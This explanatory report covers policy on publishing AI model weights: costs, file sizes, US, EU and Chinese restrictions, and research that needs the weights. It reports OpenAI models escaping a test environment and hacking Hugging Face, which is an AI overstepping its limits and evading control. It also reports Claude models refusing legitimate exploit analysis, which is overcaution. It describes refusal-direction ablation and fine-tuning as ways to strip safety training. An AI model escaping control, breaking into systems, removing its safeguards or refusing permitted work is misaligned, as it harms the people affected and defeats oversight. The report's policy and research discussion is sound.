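# Restrictions on releasing AI model weights: effects on researchers and on malicious access

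## What model weights are and what publishing them does

Model weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that determine what a trained AI model outputs for a given input. A large language model consists of billions or trillions of weights and a relatively short program that multiplies and adds them in a fixed order. Anyone with the weights and a powerful enough computer can run, study and change the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others post them online for anyone to download, and governments have proposed to license, block or forbid such releases.

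Supporters of publication say it helps research, competition and outside scrutiny. Opponents fear that it helps people produce disinformation, scams, sexual images of real people or biological weapons. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) traces both sets of claims to the same few properties of a published model, which follow largely from weights being an ordinary computer file.

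### Training, fine-tuning and running a model

A model starts with random weights. During training, the developer feeds it text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program compares this prediction with the token that follows. It then calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have reduced the error, and shifts the weight a little in that direction. After trillions of tokens, the model predicts text well. Further rounds of training turn it into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests.

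Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a small dataset to change its behaviour. Running the model does not change its weights.

The costs differ by many orders of magnitude. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is counted in FLOP. A common rule of thumb puts it at six operations per parameter per token: two to make the prediction and about four to work out the corrections. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of training text, that gives

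6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

Running the model needs only the two operations for the prediction, so a thousand-token answer takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. Training uses as much computation as six billion such answers. Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens, the length of about a hundred novels, takes 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or 1/200,000 of the computation used in the original training.

Training a model also costs far more than fine-tuning or running it, and people who download the weights don't have to pay for that training again. Meta needed 3.3 million hours on Nvidia A100 chips to train its Llama 2 models, which Kapoor and colleagues priced at about $6 million at February 2024 cloud rates. At those rates, fine-tuning with one 200,000th of the computing time would cost $30. Fine-tuning costs more in practice because people make failed attempts and use their hardware less efficiently,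 but it can still fit a hobbyist's budget. Amazon (2026) reported that running its new model Ergo cost an average of $1.41 per task on an internal software engineering test.

### The size of the file

Developers commonly store each weight as a 16-bit number, which takes 2 bytes, so a model with 70 billion parameters takes 140 GB. Quantization, which rounds each weight to a coarser value, shrinks the file. At 4 bits per weight, the same model takes 35 GB, usually with some loss of quality. A file that size fits on a cheap memory stick, and a one-gigabit internet connection can transfer it in about five minutes.

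The largest open-weight models are much bigger. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, put the file at about 5.6 TB in 16-bit form and 1.4 TB at 4 bits, and noted that a single machine with consumer graphics cards almost certainly can't run it. But the full version fits on one large hard disk and can be transferred in half a day over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

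Hardware restricts who can run such a model at home more than who can own a copy, and this restriction loosens with time. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) advertises a model of 816 billion parameters, about 408 GB at 4 bits, for use on Apple desktop computers. The model uses only 42 billion of its parameters for any one token, so the computer does far less arithmetic than the total suggests, though it must still hold the whole file in memory. People without suitable machines can rent them by the hour.

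### Hosted, open-weight and open-source models

A hosted model stays on its provider's servers, and customers use it through an app or a programming interface. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. If the developer also publishes the training data and code, the model is fully open-source. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) gives Claude and GPT as examples of hosted models; Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi as open-weight ones; and OLMo and Pythia, both from non-profit groups, as open-source ones.

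| What an outsider can do | Hosted | Open-weight | Fully open-source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | Yes, on the provider's terms | Yes, on owned or rented machines | Yes, on owned or rented machines |
| Inspect | Mostly the outputs | Weights and internal calculations | Also the training data and code |
| Alter | Only as far as the provider allows | Freely | Freely, including retraining from the start |
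| Run offline | No | Yes, with enough hardware | Yes, with enough hardware |
| Keep | No, the provider can change or withdraw it | Indefinitely | Indefinitely |

These categories overlap a little in practice. Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model through the programming interface, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.5 in early 2024, though the provider decides which methods to offer. Nvidia publishes much, but not all, of the training data for its Nemotron models.

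People often call open-weight models "open source", but the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of the term, objects. Its *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* argues that weights alone do not let people fully study or modify a system, because the developer's choices about data remain hidden. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that supplied the information about training data that the Initiative's definition requires.

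The weights matter most for regulation. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) observe in *Beyond the Binary* that anyone with a model's weights can put it to a new purpose, even without the data and code needed to rebuild it from scratch. Licences offer weak protection against this. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them.

### What a developer gives up

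The dispute over publication rests partly on the fact that people can copy a published file without limit. Each copy works as well as the original and costs only the storage. A developer may restrict downloads to approved users, but the restriction is hard to enforce once any of them shares the file, as Meta found with the first LLaMA model in March 2023.

The developer also cannot recall the file. It can ask a download site to remove the page, which stops new downloads there but leaves existing copies in place. If researchers discover a dangerous ability six months after release, the provider of a hosted model can block the relevant requests, fix the model for all customers at once, or withdraw it. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version and hope that people switch, but those who want the dangerous ability have no reason to.

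Third, developers use training, filters and monitoring to try to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks, but the filters and monitoring run on the provider's servers, alongside a hosted model. When someone runs an open-weight model on a private machine, the developer cannot see how it is used or suspend the user. Commercial services that host open-weight models know which models their customers use, so Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could arrange some monitoring with them, though this would not cover private machines.

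Safety training changes the weights themselves, so anyone who downloads them also gets the model's tendency to refuse, but can remove it by fine-tuning. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which users did so through small changes that looked harmless, and standard tests often missed the damage.

Hosted models have weak points too. People trick them into answering prohibited requests, and customers who buy fine-tuning from a provider can weaken the model's safety training. Control by the provider also hinders honest users. A hospital or bank may be unable to send confidential records to an outside company. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) describes a more serious case from July 2026, when two OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main website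 for sharing open models. Hugging Face's staff first tried using Claude models to help analyse the attack. The models refused much of the work because their safeguards treated studying an exploit like launching one, so the staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

### Who publishes weights in late 2026

The strongest models are hosted. Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models private, as does Meta with its most advanced system, Muse Wonder. Open-weight models are common just below this level. On 1 September 2026, Mozilla counted four closed models at the top of one widely used index and four open ones directly behind them.

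Chinese companies lead in open-weight models. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro first among these models on 3 December, about three months behind the best closed models. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai also publish strong models, and Baidu, which used to keep its models closed, now releases some of its flagships, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025). Lambert and Brand (2026) found that Chinese open models overtook American ones in adoption in the summer of 2025 and then widened their lead.

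Western developers have also released open-weight models. Meta released Muse Spark Open in October 2026, and Amazon released Ergo on 1 December. Raschka ranked Ergo first among American open-weight models. The French company Mistral published its trillion-parameter Large 4 model at the end of October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*).

Much other work builds on these releases. In March 2026, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) counted more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family. By December the figure had passed 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), and Hugging Face hosted over 3 million public models. However, the Open Source Initiative cites data showing that about 200 models account for nearly half of all downloads from the site, so a rule that binds only a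 few large developers could still affect a large share of users.

### Marginal risk

A published model can help someone do harm and still make little difference, if that person could have done the same with a search engine. Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what is possible with tools already available. Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for assessing it:

1. Identify the threat: the type of misuse, the way it would work, and the people who might attempt it with the resources they have.
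2. Establish how much of this harm already occurs without open models.
3. Establish which defences already exist, from spam filters to criminal law.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm, given those existing risks and defences.
5. Judge how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The researchers examined two cases and reached opposite conclusions. The first was the automated search for security flaws in software. Attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the same tools to find and fix flaws first, and the researchers knew of no case in which attackers had succeeded with an open model. In February 2024 they judged the marginal risk low, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, but they expected such judgements to need revision as models improved.

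The second case was sexual imagery of real people made without their consent. Photo-editing software had made this possible for decades, but open image models allowed people with no special skill to produce such pictures of a particular person, and users could easily get around any built-in restrictions. Here the researchers found considerable marginal risk and no good defence, so a single verdict on open models would not have been right for both cases.

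They compared seven earlier studies of misuse with the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. This shows only that those studies had not demonstrated an increase in danger, not that the dangers are small.

How much risk a new open-weight model adds depends on what it is compared with. It may add a lot compared with a search engine, less compared with a hosted model whose safeguards often fail, and almost nothing compared with an open-weight model released the month before. The last comparison can mislead, because a series of releases that each add very little risk may together add a great deal. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the framework has other limits. It covers only dangers that someone has already thought of, and it offers no way to weigh the risks of a release against its benefits or to count what society loses when a developer withholds a model.

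### Two questions about a ban

The case for or against a ban therefore depends on two questions. The first is how much a ban would hinder legitimate users, such as academics who examine a model's internal workings, hobbyists who adapt models at home, and small companies that build products on them. These people would mostly obey the law, so the ban would affect them fully.

What a ban would deny people who intend harm depends on how determined they are. Opportunists use whatever is easy to reach, and a ban might stop many of them. A determined actor, meaning a person, group or state willing to spend money and time and take legal risks to obtain a model, has more options. Such an actor could use copies of models already published, download new ones from abroad, steal the weights of a hosted model, train a model in secret, or distill one, which means training it on another model's outputs.

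A ban that stopped only opportunists could still be worthwhile where they cause most of the harm. Sexual imagery seems to be such a case, since the typical offender is an individual or an online group targeting acquaintances and public figures. But many of the relevant image models already run on a phone or laptop, and Kapoor and colleagues concluded that stopping their spread was generally no longer feasible.

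## The restrictions proposed and whom each one binds

Governments can require approval before a developer releases a model's weights, require a license to send them abroad, forbid people in their own country to import or use foreign models, or place duties on the companies that store and run models. US officials and legislators have tried or debated all of these measures since 2023. The European Union has a general AI law that partially exempts open models, and China has held talks on restricting the export of its own weights.

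### Bans on publishing, possession and use

A ban on publishing forbids developers from posting model weights. It directly binds only the few organisations that can afford to train a frontier model, and people who have already downloaded a copy can legally keep it. A ban on possession makes it illegal to keep a copy, so it binds every student, hobbyist and company that has one.

Bans on use vary in scope. In January 2025, Texas banned the app made by the Chinese company DeepSeek from government-issued devices, but state employees could still use it on their own computers.

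Bans on possessing an AI model are rare. The British government included one in its Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025. The bill created an offence of possessing, adapting or supplying an AI model made or adapted to produce sexual images of children, with up to five years in prison. The offence depends on the model's purpose, so ordinary image models stay legal.

A general language model has no single purpose that marks it as dangerous, since the same weights can draft a letter or help plan a cyberattack. Legislators have therefore looked to other criteria for deciding which models to restrict, mainly training compute, the developer's spending and the country of origin.

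### How the dispute developed

In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and asked the Commerce Department to study open weights. In July 2024 the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration reported that it had found too little evidence to justify restricting them. It advised the government to monitor the risks and left open the possibility of restrictions later. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

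In the summer of 2026, Trump signed an executive order on voluntary federal reviews of new models. Within days, a group of House members released a 269-page draft bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft includes fines of up to $1 million a day, according to a summary from the office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the draft with the Democrat Lori Trahan.

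On 12 June the Commerce Department issued a directive on two hosted models from the American company Anthropic, and both went offline worldwide. In July attention turned to Chinese open-weight models. Masnick (2026), a critic of the idea, described how people in Washington were discussing a ban on them, using arguments made earlier against TikTok. The chipmaker Nvidia organised an open letter opposing such a ban, which most of the AI industry signed but Anthropic did not.

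Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act followed the same month, the latter days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that the kill switch bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to shut down or slow models the department considers too dangerous.

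Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill in September that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws.

Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in October. The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026) described a power to block the launch of a model that risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026), Hashim judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent.

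By early December Congress had three main proposals before it: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. None is law, and any that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

The table lists the main measures in the order in which the following sections discuss them.

| Measure | Who must comply | What it forbids or requires | Main sanction | Status in December 2026 |
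|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Developers of advanced models | No release without approval | Refusal of approval | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Frontier developers | Federal testing and safety standards before deployment | Blocked release, civil penalties, liability to third parties | Discussion draft |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Leading AI companies | Ability to shut down, slow or suspend models | Federal shutdown order | Proposed in July, not law |
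| FRONTIER Act, revised | Frontier developers | Evaluation of advanced models | Blocked release | Before the House |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Developers above a compute threshold | No deployment, including open release, without federal testing | At least $1 million a day | Proposed in 2025, not law |
| Export rule on weights (ECCN 4E091) | Holders of closed weights above 10²⁶ FLOP | Licence for transfers abroad | Up to 20 years in prison and $1 million | Withdrawn in May 2025 |
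| Commerce directive on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Anthropic | Restricted access to two hosted models | Export-law penalties | Issued on 12 June |
| S.321 | Everyone in the United States | No import of Chinese AI technology | Up to 20 years in prison and $1 million | Introduced in January 2025, not law |
| Sanctions or Entity List designations | Americans dealing with listed Chinese developers | Depends on the list | Up to 20 years in prison and $1 million | Discussed in July |
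| Customer checks by cloud providers | American cloud companies and their foreign resellers | Identify foreign customers and report large training runs | Civil and criminal penalties | Proposed in January 2024 |
| Chinese export limits | Chinese developers | Limits on sending weights abroad | None announced | Under discussion |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU | Documentation, plus risk controls for the largest models | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force |

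### Approval before release

All three main American bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared them in early December.

The MONITOR Act comes closest to a licensing system. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and private verification organisations would test the model. Hashim and colleagues note that this would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service.

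A regulator can later withdraw a hosted model's licence, but approval of an open-weight release is final in practice. A careful regulator would therefore demand stronger evidence before approving the release of weights, so a licensing law could restrict open-weight models more than hosted ones even if it never mentions open weights.

#### The SAFE AI Act and open release

The SAFE AI Act would go further than the MONITOR Act. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

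The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could also require companies to set and follow limits on how fast capabilities grow. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months.

The provisions of this draft that Hashim and colleagues describe include no ban on publishing weights, though critics claim the draft would end open release. The sponsors' announcement, the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), doesn't mention open weights. In it, the sponsors promise civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" for serious and immediate dangers.

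The critics' prediction could still come true for the most capable models, depending on how the regulator writes the safety standards. Open-weight models can meet a standard that requires them to refuse ordinary users' requests for help with biological weapons. If the standard also requires them to refuse after someone has fine-tuned them, few or none could pass today, and the rule would amount to a ban on open release above the bill's threshold.

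Liability raises a similar problem. Suppose a stranger downloads a model, removes its safeguards and connects it to a program that breaks into a hospital's computers by mistake. If the law holds the original developer responsible, anyone who publishes weights takes on unlimited liability for uses they can't monitor. If the law instead holds responsible the person who altered or ran the model, developers can still afford to publish weights. The final bill would need to settle who is liable for modified copies.

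Requiring a way to halt a model raises the same difficulty. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to build in the technical ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their powerful systems. No developer can do this to a model running on someone else's computer, so the Act, read literally, would stop companies from releasing those systems' weights.

California's legislature faced this problem in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill that limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control. This limit left open release possible, but the governor vetoed the bill for other reasons. A similar clause could solve the problem in the federal bills.

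#### The FRONTIER Act

The original July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) explicitly addresses open weights. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) gives the bill's number as H.R. 9925. The July version defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. "Deploying" such a model means making it available to others for use, modification or copying, which clearly includes posting its weights. Giving it to outsiders mainly for development or evaluation does not count as deployment, so a developer could still share the weights with a testing laboratory.

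The July version also lists the release of weights as an example of a "substantial modification", meaning a significant change in deployment that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that already offered a model through an app would therefore need to assess it again before publishing the weights. But the bill would not forbid publication in general. It requires companies to protect "nonpublic model weights" from theft, which implies that some weights can lawfully be public.

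The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It excludes information that people can find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. This measures a new model's marginal risk against a library or search engine, so a developer could not justify a release by pointing to an existing open-weight model. But the definition also covers weapons assistance only if it is "not publicly available". A lawyer could argue that a model anyone can download makes such assistance public, in which case the two clauses would conflict.

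Under the bill, mitigation is acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The benefits of open release to researchers and small companies could therefore help a model pass, but the bill gives no formula for weighing them against a small chance of many deaths.

The bill would impose duties only on developers that meet thresholds for revenue and AI spending. A "large frontier developer" must have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. It would have to publish and follow a safety framework and pay for a yearly outside audit. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also have to be assessed by a licensed verification organisation. One of the bill's sponsors, quoted by the Office of Congressman Jay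 Obernolte, said it applied to only a "handful of companies".

These tests exempt almost everyone who modifies open models. The compute count includes the original training as well as later fine-tuning, so a slightly altered copy of a frontier model still counts as one. But a university or hobbyist who made that copy would fall far short of $1 billion in AI spending, and so would have none of these duties. A large technology company that fine-tuned the same model might well have them.

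The compute threshold may also leave out many open-weight models. Muse Spark Open, the model Meta published in October, uses 42 billion parameters for each token. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, reaching the threshold would take

10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 42 × 10⁹) ≈ 4 × 10¹⁴ tokens,

or about 400 trillion. Alibaba reported training its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens in 2025, roughly a tenth as many. Further training after the main run adds to the count, but a developer would need a great deal of it to make up the difference. A model can thus be among the best open ones and still fall outside the bill.

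The July version lets the regulator raise the thresholds but not lower them. If better methods allow developers to reach the same capability with less computation, dangerous models could fall further below the thresholds over time. The limit on lowering them does at least protect small developers from a sudden change in the rules.

Trahan's revised version would let the government block dangerous models, but it sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it. Like the SAFE and MONITOR bills, the revision leaves stronger state laws in place, whereas the sponsors had presented the original as a single national standard. This could matter a great deal for open weights, because a provider can try to keep a hosted model out of one state, but a developer can't do that with a public download. One state's strict law might therefore affect releases nationwide.

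An earlier bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, expressly treats open-source release as deployment. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed it in autumn 2025. The bill would require systems above a compute threshold to undergo testing by the Department of Energy, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The penalty would be at least $1 million for each day of violation.

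### Export controls

An export control requires a government licence to send goods, software or knowledge abroad or to foreign persons. The Biden administration first applied export controls to model weights in January 2025, in its last days. The Commerce Department created a category, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Companies based in the United States and eighteen partner countries could move these weights more freely, while others generally needed a licence.

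The rule did not restrict open-weight models. US export law generally exempts information already published without restrictions on its further spread, and the department judged that the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks for now. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, since guarding them would achieve little. Each new best open model would therefore have shortened the list of controlled models.

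Oddly, the rule required a company to get a licence to send a powerful model privately to a customer in a restricted country, but not to publish the same model for the whole world. The rule can still be defended as a measure against theft and secret transfers, but it did not restrict open release. A government that wanted to restrict open release would have had to change the publication exemption.

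The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was withdrawing the wider regulation that contained the rule, two days before companies had to comply with it.

#### The directive of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the department used its export powers on hosted models, issuing a directive that took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline worldwide.

Under US export law, a restriction on foreigners can also cut off Americans. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. A company that sells access to a model usually knows a customer's payment details and network address but not their citizenship, and many of its own engineers may be foreign nationals. If it can't separate foreign users from American ones, the only way to be sure of complying is to close the service to everyone.

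Access to a hosted model may not count as an export, because the weights stay on the provider's server and the customer receives only text. In 2009 the Commerce Department advised that supplying computing capacity over the internet was a service that export rules did not cover. The House of Representatives passed a bill in September 2024 to extend the rules to remote access, which suggests that its members saw a gap in the law, but the Senate did not pass it.

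The government has a stronger case when the answers themselves contain controlled technology, such as detailed instructions for making a missile part. But that would more readily justify controlling those answers than closing a whole service.

The publication exemption protects open-weight models but not hosted ones. Under existing law, the department could try to stop foreigners from using a model on Anthropic's servers, but it had no comparable power over a similar model whose weights were already public. A strict reading of export law could therefore push some developers to publish their weights, although a government worried about misuse would want the opposite.

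### Import bans and sanctions

Approval rules and export controls mainly bind American developers, while many of the strongest open-weight models come from China. Import bans are meant to cover those models, and they affect far more people than the other two restrictions do.

Senator Hawley introduced the broadest proposal, S.321, in January 2025, days after DeepSeek's R1 model drew worldwide attention. The bill, which has not become law, would ban imports of AI technology and intellectual property developed in China, as well as similar exports to China. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine under US export law. The bill has no exception for small users, so a student who downloaded Qwen or Kimi from a Chinese website could be committing a crime.

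S.321 mainly bans importing Chinese technology, so someone who already had a copy of a model when the ban took effect would be in a better position than someone who downloaded it afterward. How the bill would treat modified versions, such as the many models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family, is less clear. If an American company fine-tunes Qwen and a French laboratory then fine-tunes the result, a court would have to decide whether importing the French version counts as importing Chinese technology.

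The options discussed in July 2026 would use existing government powers. One is to place Chinese developers on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which requires a licence to send American goods, software or technology to a listed company. Listing can slow a developer's future work by making it harder to buy chips, but Americans can still download and use the weights it publishes. The department listed the developer Zhipu in January 2025. The company, now called Z.ai, continued to publish models, including GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face's staff turned to in July 2026.

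Financial sanctions would affect users more directly. They generally forbid Americans to deal in a sanctioned company's property or receive its services. Criminal penalties for violations can reach 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. But the law behind most such sanctions exempts "informational materials", and no court has decided whether model weights qualify.

In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury could not sanction certain programs of the cryptocurrency service Tornado Cash, because nobody owned or controlled them and they were therefore not property. Model weights differ in that a company usually claims rights in them and attaches a licence, but they may raise a similar difficulty because the developer can't stop others from using a published copy.

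The government can also ban a supplier without penalizing its users. In June 2024 the Commerce Department barred the Russian company Kaspersky from selling or updating its antivirus software in the United States, but said people who kept using it would face no penalty. The measure could work because antivirus software soon loses its value without updates. An open-weight model doesn't need updates to keep working, so a similar order would mainly deter businesses that want support or fear legal trouble. Any broad ban would also face constitutional limits.

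### Duties on hosts and cloud providers

Most people get open-weight models from a few websites and run the largest ones on rented machines, so governments can regulate a small number of companies instead of every user. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not adopted the proposal when President Trump revoked the executive order behind its AI provisions a year later.

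The proposal was meant to inform the government about large training runs on American hardware. It would not have forbidden anyone to train, publish or possess a model. It was not aimed at hobbyists who fine-tuned small models, though foreign customers of any size would have had to prove their identity. Companies that train on their own computers would not have been covered.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act treats websites that make frontier models available for copying, such as Hugging Face, as deploying them. But its main duties apply to companies that train frontier models and meet the financial tests, so storing another developer's weights would not by itself trigger them.

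A ban aimed at hosts would have to name them and cover copies uploaded by users as well as those from the original developer. Even then, a government might not be able to enforce it against sites abroad.

### China's talks on its own weights

China itself could also restrict Chinese models. Its government has held talks on limiting the export of Chinese weights, and it already has a legal tool for this, a catalogue of technologies that companies may not send abroad without permission. In August 2020, while the United States was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok, China added recommendation algorithms like TikTok's to the catalogue.

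A similar entry for model weights would bind Chinese developers. If it covered public downloads, they would need permission to post a model where foreigners could get it. That requirement could reduce the supply of new open-weight models more than any of the American bills, since Chinese developers publish most of the strongest open-weight models. A limit on private transfers alone would change little for researchers and hobbyists abroad. Under either rule, they would still have the copies they had already downloaded.

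### The European Union's partial exemption

The EU's AI Act is more permissive. It regulates general-purpose models but does not require a licence to publish them. Since August 2025, providers have had to document how they built a model, give information to companies that use it, adopt a copyright compliance policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open models are exempt from only the first two duties.

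To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission interpreted this to exclude licences that permit only research use, and those that impose extra conditions on companies with very many users, as Meta's Llama licence did. Models that people must pay to use do not qualify either.

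The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". The law presumes such risk when a model is trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the usual American threshold, although a provider can contest the classification. Providers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect them against cyberattacks, whether or not the weights are public.

DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024 uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. This works out to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. Muse Spark Open would pass that threshold after training on about 40 trillion tokens, so the European rules are much more likely than the FRONTIER Act to cover the strongest open models.

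These duties do not prohibit publication, but the Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall would not affect copies that other people already have.

The guidelines also exempt most people who modify models. Generally, someone who fine-tunes a model legally becomes its provider only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computation it took to train the original. Ordinary fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of that, so hobbyists and university groups would rarely come near the limit.

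## Research that needs the weights themselves

Researchers can often test a hosted model's accuracy, bias or persuasiveness by sending it questions and studying the answers. But some work involves reading the model's internal calculations, changing its weights, keeping an unchanged copy for years, or using it on data that must stay on site. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that many ordinary experiments also rest on assumptions that researchers can currently check only for open-weight models. For example, the provider of a hosted model may add hidden instructions to each question.

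### Reading and editing internal calculations

Interpretability research tries to explain how a model arrives at its answers. As a model processes text, each layer passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Researchers record these numbers, look for patterns that go with a concept or behaviour, and change the patterns to test whether they cause it. The provider of a hosted model normally returns only text, sometimes with the probabilities of a few tokens, so outsiders can't do this. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists interpretability and some alignment research among the work that programming interfaces alone don't support.

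In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues used this method to study why chat models refuse harmful requests. They worked with 13 open-weight models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model they averaged the activations over a set of harmful requests, did the same for harmless ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. The difference is a direction, r, in the space of possible activations. To remove it from an activation x, they calculated

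x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂,

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. This takes away the part of x that points along r and leaves the rest alone. With the direction removed, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests. With it added, they refused harmless ones too. The result helps explain why refusal training is so fragile, but it also gives anyone who has the weights a cheap way to undo that training.

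### Changing how a model learns

Researchers also train models in slightly different ways and compare the results. The comparison works only if everything except the factor under study stays the same. The fine-tuning services providers sell rarely allow this much control.

In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues published a study of reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's answers and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open-weight model, on mathematics problems. Its score on a standard set of 500 problems rose by about 29 percentage points when they rewarded correct answers, and by about 21 when they assigned rewards at random. Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models. The training had apparently brought out skills the Qwen model already had, which cast doubt on studies that had credited new training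 methods with gains measured on Qwen alone. The researchers needed control over the rewards and several model families to compare in order to discover this.

Studies of a model's original training need more than the finished weights. Jacob Springer and colleagues (2025) used OLMo-1B, a fully open-source model whose developers also publish copies saved at intermediate stages of that training. They gave two of these copies the same instruction tuning. The copy originally trained on 3 trillion tokens then scored over 2% worse on several benchmarks than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, so longer training had made the model harder to adapt. Most developers of open-weight models publish neither intermediate copies nor training data, so outsiders can't do this kind of work on their models.

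### Repeating an experiment later

Other scientists can check a published experiment only while the model it used is still available. In *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) examined 74,029 papers published since 2018 in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing, and found 20,575 that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. As of June 2026, 71.6% of these papers had used at least one version that its provider had retired or scheduled for retirement, and 34.3% had used one that had already shut down. For 1,348 papers, all the closed models they used were no longer available.

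Providers also update models without notice, and authors often fail to record which version they used. Only 14% of the mentions of closed models included an exact version. Florian Angermeir and colleagues tried to reproduce software engineering studies that relied on OpenAI models and could not fully reproduce any, though retired models were only one of several causes.

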